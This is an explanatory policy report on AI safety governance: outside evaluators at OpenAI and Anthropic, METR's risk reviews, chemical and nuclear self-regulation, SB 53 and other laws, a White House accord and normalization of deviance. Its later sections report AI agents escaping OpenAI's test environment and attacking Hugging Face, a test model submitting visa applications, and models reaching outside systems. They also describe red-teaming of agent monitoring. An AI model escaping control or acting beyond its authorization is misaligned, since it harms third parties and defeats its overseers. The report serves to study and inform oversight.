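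OpenAI can ask its assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Its agreement with Apollo Research lets it request redactions even of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits an essential part of the agreement.

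The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are tighter. The pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for access, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders may most need to hear about those models, because no customer can test them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and will publicly list the requests that OpenAI turned down.

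Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

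### Who pays the assessors, and who can remove them

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, while Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, alongside METR's work. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic also admitted that money from a shared pool or from government would be better. Without strict terms, the size of the investment is weak evidence that Anthropic takes safety seriously, because a careless lab could spend the same amount on a friendly evaluator. Accenture also earns money by helping its clients use AI.

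METR has a different weakness. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also helped invent the kind of safety framework it now checks. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

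The point about revocation is right, and only an outside authority could fix the problem. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because METR has published a good deal that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* list this alongside a similar exercise at OpenAI in October.

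### What METR concluded about Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, and that its own tests of the model had helped persuade it.

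The October review concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the rating was probably correct, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with the rating mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

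So the "low risk" conclusion mostly reflected the models' limited abilities and is little evidence of how careful Anthropic is. The same safeguards would deserve a worse rating if the model were more capable. A customer who read only the conclusion could easily miss this.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) covered a different finding from METR's work that day, that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, although Amodei had called for slowing down.

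### Whether safety talk is advertising

Some critics think a reputation for safety mainly helps a company keep building AI. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, says that leaders of AI companies admit the technology might destroy humanity and excuse themselves by promising to race more safely than their competitors. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the race stopped. He argues that anyone who takes on such a responsibility should also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

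Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, made a more detailed case against Anthropic in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his nine examples, which include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, the dropped promise to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei replied publicly and at length. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of these better, but called others ordinary business. He listed ways that safety had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology questions, the clash with the Pentagon, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for everyone.

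Spence's condition helps to show which items on this list are good evidence. Giving up the Pentagon contract is strong evidence, because a company that didn't care about the issue would have taken the money. Strict filters are fairly good evidence, since they turn away legitimate customers, though they also protect the company from being blamed for a disaster. Amodei's support for controls on chip exports to China is weak evidence, because any American lab, careful or not, gains if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on the list were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

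A specific claim can be useful even if it is made purely as advertising, because critics can check it. When OpenAI announced its assessors without mentioning Altman's earlier promise, Mowshowitz and Von Arx compared the terms with that promise. In the pledge example, a careless lab stops gaining from the pledge once its chance of exposure passes 39%, so every outsider who checks makes the pledge more informative. Anthropic has also filed to go public, and investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important.

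This kind of enforcement has limits. By the end of November the criticism had not changed OpenAI's terms, although Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Criticism also falls hardest on the companies that promise and disclose the most. Critics could compare Anthropic's pace of development with Amodei's call for restraint because Anthropic had let METR measure that pace. xAI has published no comparable assessment, so critics can't make the same comparison for xAI.

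## Do safety norms need law behind them?

Critics can only check what a company chooses to disclose, whereas a law can make every company disclose the same things. A regulatory backstop is a law, or a believable threat of one, that applies if voluntary practice fails. American chemical makers and nuclear power companies each set out to police themselves after a disaster, with very different results. The nuclear companies had a regulator that could close a reactor. The chemical makers had to obey pollution laws, but for years they lost nothing by joining their industry's safety programme and ignoring it.

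### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members accepted six codes of practice on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning, and assessed their own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

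*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the toxic release figures that American factories must file with the government, covering about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. Members improved no faster than non-members, and on some estimates more slowly. Companies that polluted more than usual for their industry were also more likely to join.

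This result fits Spence's account of signals. Joining was little harder for a heavy polluter than for a careful company, so outsiders could learn almost nothing about a company from its membership. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the work to others.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants belonging to non-members. But in a companion study the same year, they estimated that the programme had cut accidents by about two-thirds. Both estimates depend heavily on how well the correction worked. If both are right, a plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company's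 own plant and workers, while most of the harm from a slow release falls on the neighbours. A programme of shared advice may be enough when companies already want the result.

From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared plants before and after this change in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* and found little sign that the requirement reduced emissions. The auditors check that a company has procedures for setting goals and correcting faults, so a company can pass without polluting any less.

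The threat of expulsion may matter more than certification. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes and found that only the forestry industry's was more likely to attract cleaner companies than dirtier ones. The forestry association had expelled members for not complying. The theory predicts this result, but one programme out of four is weak evidence.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

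On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard study of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry. The companies also had money at stake, because federal law makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

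Every company with a commercial reactor joined the institute. Every year or two, it sent a team of perhaps 15 or 20 people to each plant for about two weeks. Some worked for the institute and others were experienced engineers and operators on loan from other companies. They watched crews in the control room, followed maintenance jobs and compared what they saw with the institute's written standards. Then they presented their findings to the company's senior managers, who had to say how they would correct each problem. The next team checked whether the company had made those corrections.

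The institute also gave each plant a score. Once a year, at a closed meeting, the institute's president showed the industry's chief executives how the plants ranked. Executives whose plants ranked near the bottom had to face peers who would share the cost of an accident there. The industry's insurer used the scores too, so the owner of a low-scoring plant could expect to pay higher premiums. The public didn't see the scores, which probably made staff more willing to speak frankly to inspectors.

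Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows that the institute could not get poor management there fixed on its own. It had warned the owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then told the company's directors, and other chief executives in the industry, that its recovery plans were inadequate. Philadelphia Electric's two most senior executives left in early 1988.

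The institute had recognised the problem first and could judge management in more detail than the regulator did. But the company's board acted only once the plant was closed and losing money every day.

Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Nobody can say how much of this improvement the institute caused, because the commission had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and no group of reactors stayed outside the institute for comparison. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The institute's inspections had missed the damage, and so had the commission.

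### What the new laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act are laws that cover the developers of the most capable AI models. The EU law sets general duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign the code must show that they comply in some other way.

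| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
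| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the company must say whether it used any | Optional, with the same disclosure | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 places its most extensive duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a report with each new model and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The EU's computing threshold is ten times lower, and its rules cover more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation.

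*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine included a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. Much of this was already normal practice at the leading labs. The more demanding bills failed, while less demanding ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

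California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and no later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has included this requirement. According to CSIS, California legislators added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them from the final text, and New York dropped them too. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying.

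Illinois is the exception because its law, SB 315, requires audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it as the third state law on frontier AI, after California's and New York's. A lab that must admit auditors to comply with Illinois law gains little by refusing them elsewhere, so one state could make audits standard practice across the country.

The voluntary norm came first here, and legislators wrote into law the part that companies had already accepted. But a large developer that decides safety frameworks are a nuisance can no longer simply withdraw its own or stop following it. The law also covers companies that don't care about their safety grades, if they are big enough and do business in the state.

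### Fines and the first enforcement

SB 53's penalty is very small for the companies it covers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. According to a securities filing that *Fortune* reported in November, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Even a hundred maximum fines would total less than a day of its revenue.

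Suppose that launching three weeks early is worth $100 million to a lab but breaks one rule in its framework. Under SB 53, the lab would still gain $99 million after paying a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be fined. If the lab had annual revenue of $20 billion and the EU could fine it 3% of that, or $600 million, launching early would be profitable only if the chance of the full fine were below one in six. Unlike a percentage of revenue, a fixed fine also matters less as the company grows.

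Laws can work by means other than fines. American safety inspectors collected only a few thousand dollars from the average workplace they visited, yet random inspections in California reduced injuries. By contrast, nobody inspects labs under SB 53, and the state relies on what the companies report.

An attack in July 2026 exposed a gap in California's rules for reporting AI incidents. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Most incidents on the law's list count only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the harm is catastrophic. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, now says the narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047 might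 well have covered the attack, because its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of severe harm.

California still took legal action against OpenAI, mostly under older laws. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena, which the state served on the company at the end of September. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported the lawsuit that followed in mid-November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53.

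California alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company had removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

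If the state wins, the case may improve testing practice more than SB 53 has. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it contains its models, and the order would put pressure on other labs, whose lawyers would all read it. Anaesthetists faced similar pressure once courts could compare their conduct with a professional standard. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years.

A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. No one appears to have been fined under California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act,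 and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

A law that makes companies keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separate and voluntary. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the RSP. It sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the RSP, where breaking them isn't an offence, and Anthropic dropped the most demanding of them two months later.

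Gallagher works for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She argues that a law of this kind can lock in the weakest version of a norm. If the company with the strongest reputation treats the law as a reason to minimise its commitments, she expects the others to do the same. Audits wouldn't help much, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with a framework designed to be easy to follow.

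The charge has some merit, but SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its promise to pause. The law lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic had submitted the RSP itself as its framework, it could still have removed the promise. It would have had to explain why, but it gave an explanation anyway.

Gallagher also dismisses the $1 million fine as too small to deter anyone, which is hard to reconcile with her account of the compliance framework. A company that didn't care about breaking the law would have no reason to write a separate, safer document for it. Anthropic's lawyers evidently thought a legal duty carried risks well beyond the fine, such as lawsuits, trouble with investors or an embarrassing official finding. That suggests a stricter law might change behaviour even if its fines stayed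 small.

The strongest argument for leaving the content of safety rules to companies is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Gallagher, thinks it is arguably a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't prescribe methods, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best ones. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but that waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 deals with this by having companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, which later laws can then draw on.

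The Carnegie report recommends going beyond SB 53 by strengthening outside evaluation and having companies give the government fuller information about serious incidents. Several people who worked on the report have a stake in the outcome. Ball, who advised on it, has since joined OpenAI. One author has joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports.

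Ball is probably right that a legislature shouldn't decide how to test a model for knowledge of biology. But a law could leave methods open and still require outside checks of the results, or notice before a company weakens a commitment. Gallagher points to corporate accounting, where an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules and a federal regulator supervises it. A similar body for AI could start by asking every company to match the best commitments that SaferAI found in the frameworks it scored.

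### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI companies use. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

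The companies agreed to four layers of control. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

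Banks have organised their risk management in a similar way for years, but most of the AI company frameworks that SaferAI scored gave internal auditors no role. The clause about breaking into systems is also a response to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models under test had reached outside systems.

The accord has no penalties. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The administration was under some pressure to act. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent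 serious harm. The same article reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. That donation makes it harder to believe that the government would be strict with the signatories.

Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the work. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. An incident at Anthropic soon prompted its first action. A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day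 clock* (Stan, 2026).

The original accord had no timetable, but the task force agreed on one with the six companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

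Dates make a pledge easier to check, as they did for the carmakers that promised automatic brakes. In January anyone can ask whether Meta or xAI has hired an auditor. But the carmakers also had a numerical target and a test that a braking system had to pass. Each AI company will choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and none of the five commitments is to publish their findings. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that an auditor who only confirms that a company has a process may not reduce harm.

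### Federal bills, state laws and the Paris Call

The federal government has also tried to stop states from passing AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, then dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with burdensome ones. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, because that takes Congress or a court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House's recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

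By June 2026, Congress had passed neither such a law nor a stricter bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Their bill would have required developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration announced the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

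Supporters of a single national law argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different ones. For frontier safety this argument is fairly weak so far, because the state laws require nearly the same documents. They differ on details such as how quickly companies must report an incident, and new laws in other states could add more differences. CSIS suggests using the states' experience as a basis for a national law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is building up a team of AI specialists and has warned against leaving regulation to Congress alone, given its record of deadlock on data protection and AI (The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

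The dispute over federal preemption weakens the legal support for safety norms even while the state laws remain in force. A company that expects Congress to override SB 53 has less reason to build its procedures around it. If Congress overrode the law without replacing it, publishing a safety framework would again depend on habit, reputation and EU rules.

The federal government can intervene quickly. After Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities in spring 2026, officials considered requiring companies to submit their most capable models for review before release. The order they issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme, but that same month they used export controls to block foreigners' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Labs therefore have reason to fear intervention, but not necessarily to follow any particular safety practice, because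 nobody has told them which practices would prevent intervention.

Other governments have tried a voluntary agreement too. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta did sign the Washington agreement, which Microsoft did not.

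### Which of the older industries AI resembles

The American part of this arrangement looks more like Responsible Care than like the nuclear institute.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear institute | Leading American labs, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | The trade association | The institute | Each company |
| Who checks | The member itself | Institute staff and engineers from other plants | The company, and outside assessors at some labs |
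| Who learns of a poor result | Few people outside the company | Every other chief executive in the industry | The public, in part |
| What a poor result costs | Almost nothing | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible closure | Criticism, a small fine, possibly a lawsuit |
| Whether a regulator can halt the work | Only under separate laws | Yes | No general power in the US, but the EU can order a model off its market |

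The labs lack a shared set of codes, which even the chemical makers had. They are closer to the nuclear companies in having some outside review. METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic and reported weaknesses that a company judging itself might have missed or kept quiet. The accord would extend outside checks to xAI and Meta and bring the results to their boards, much as the institute took its findings to chief executives. The labs' reputations are also now linked, since the escape of one company's agents led officials to investigate several companies.

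The comparison with nuclear power has limits. The power companies Rees studied mostly sold electricity in their own regions and rarely competed for customers, so they could lend one another engineers and discuss their failures openly. OpenAI probably wouldn't let Google's engineers watch its researchers for two weeks, and Anthropic wouldn't want to show its rivals how fast its research is going. A similar institute for AI would need inspectors who don't work for any lab.

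Safety norms would also need consequences for companies that ignore them. Philadelphia Electric disregarded its peers' warnings for years, although it shared the cost of any accident with them and had no competitor about to overtake it. An AI company racing its competitors has much more to lose by stopping to fix a fault. Insurers could charge higher premiums to companies that don't stop, but they have shown little willingness to cover this risk. That leaves governments, and so far only the EU has a standing power to take a model off the market because of the risks it poses. Even that power does not stop a company from training the model or using it internally, which is what OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

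## What happens to safety rules inside an AI company when a launch is due?

No American regulator has a general power to hold back a new AI model, so the company that built it decides when it is safe enough to release. The executives who decide are also responsible for revenue, and they often know that a competitor is about to launch something similar. The leading labs have published rules for making this decision, but between May 2025 and September 2026, companies followed them in some launches and bent or ignored them in others.

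### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. They decide in advance what score on each test would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold.

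The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers even a high score alongside all the other evidence, including how good the tests were, and can ask for slower checks such as laboratory studies. If it finds that the model has reached the High level, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent it and how much risk remains. The group then recommends a release, asks for more evidence or concludes that the safeguards aren't good enough.

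The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and can decide without them, since the group has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board can reverse a decision, so on paper it is the only body that can stop a chief executive who wants to launch. The framework sets no minimum time for any of these steps. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because it now releases models more often.

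The standard for safeguards is also loose. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and in practice OpenAI's leaders decide whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the framework says almost nothing about how sure the company has to be.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well staffed this process is. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

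Under Anthropic's rules in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, made the equivalent decision. They had to inform the board before releasing a model that needed stricter safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic has relied more on risk reports that assess its models together every few months. Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case once a model reaches a critical ability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A body within the company has to approve it before the model is released. None of the three companies gives an outside evaluator a vote on the release.

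Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a second document, written for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet the laws in California and the EU. The *Preparedness Framework* still governs OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, so the company could break its stricter rules without necessarily breaking the law.

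### What Diane Vaughan found at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, although engineers had warned against it the night before. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safe practice as normal because it has not yet led to disaster.

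The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber rings sealed the joints between them. The design assumed hot gas would never damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, so they accepted damage within that margin. Later flights came back with worse damage, and each time the engineers found a reason to accept it. They made these decisions in formal reviews, with data, and the shuttles kept landing safely.

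Schedule pressure made these judgements easier to accept. NASA had promised frequent flights to justify the shuttle's budget, and its staff took the timetable for granted. On the night of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. NASA managers replied that the data didn't prove that cold had caused the damage. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew the objection. The engineers found that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when they had expected to be asked whether it was safe.

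Vaughan's third element was that information did not reach the people who needed it. The officials who gave the final approval never learned of that night's argument. NASA's reports became shorter as they moved up the hierarchy. Despite years of doubt about the rings, the reports that reached senior managers described a problem that engineers had under control. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

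Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and believed the launch was safe. That is more worrying for an AI company than recklessness would be, because a lab could complete every step in its safety framework and still make the same mistake.

### How well the theory fits AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI labs are already drifting in this way. They look for production pressure, false assurance from past success, and organisational barriers to information. They add a fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, illustrated by the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees did much of the aircraft's certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled agency engineers who objected.

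AI labs write their own safety rules, run most of the tests and judge the results, as OpenAI's framework shows. Several safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that their companies put products ahead of safety. OpenAI has published a report on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

Barkett and colleagues' central claim about production pressure is that the burden of proof at AI labs has shifted as it did at NASA. They support it mostly by analogy. Of the four works they cite for it, three date from 2014 to 2018 and discuss AI races in theory. None of the four is a study of how a lab decided on a release. For her study of NASA, Vaughan had the minutes, memos and testimony of a presidential inquiry, and nobody outside the labs has comparable records.

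The choice of cases is another weakness. *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the Three Mile Island reactor all ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no conclusive proof. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these mechanisms in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare. If so, finding them at an AI lab is weak evidence of how close that lab is to an accident.

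They do propose a useful test. If companies are learning, they should revise their safety rules after new information about risk. If they are drifting, the revisions should follow what competitors do, and the wording should become more permissive. OpenAI's record is mixed. Its 2025 framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, though it must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But in August 2026, OpenAI tightened its practices because of the Hugging Face attack and a worrying test result.

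The attack is better evidence of false assurance than most of what the paper cites. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, and warned that this was about to change. A year later, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

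### Three disputed releases

Gallagher, of the Midas Project, describes three launches in which companies appeared to depart from their own rules. Gallagher is a critic of these companies, but their own documents support much of the account.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it conceded that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

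OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded the wording was clear.

The text mostly supports the critics. The framework's table mentions long-range autonomy only in the column that describes the danger, not in the column that lists what OpenAI must do. An appendix gives OpenAI a better argument, because it allows the company to meet the requirement by showing that a model can't act autonomously. But the expected evidence is tests of autonomy, and OpenAI said it had no reliable ones.

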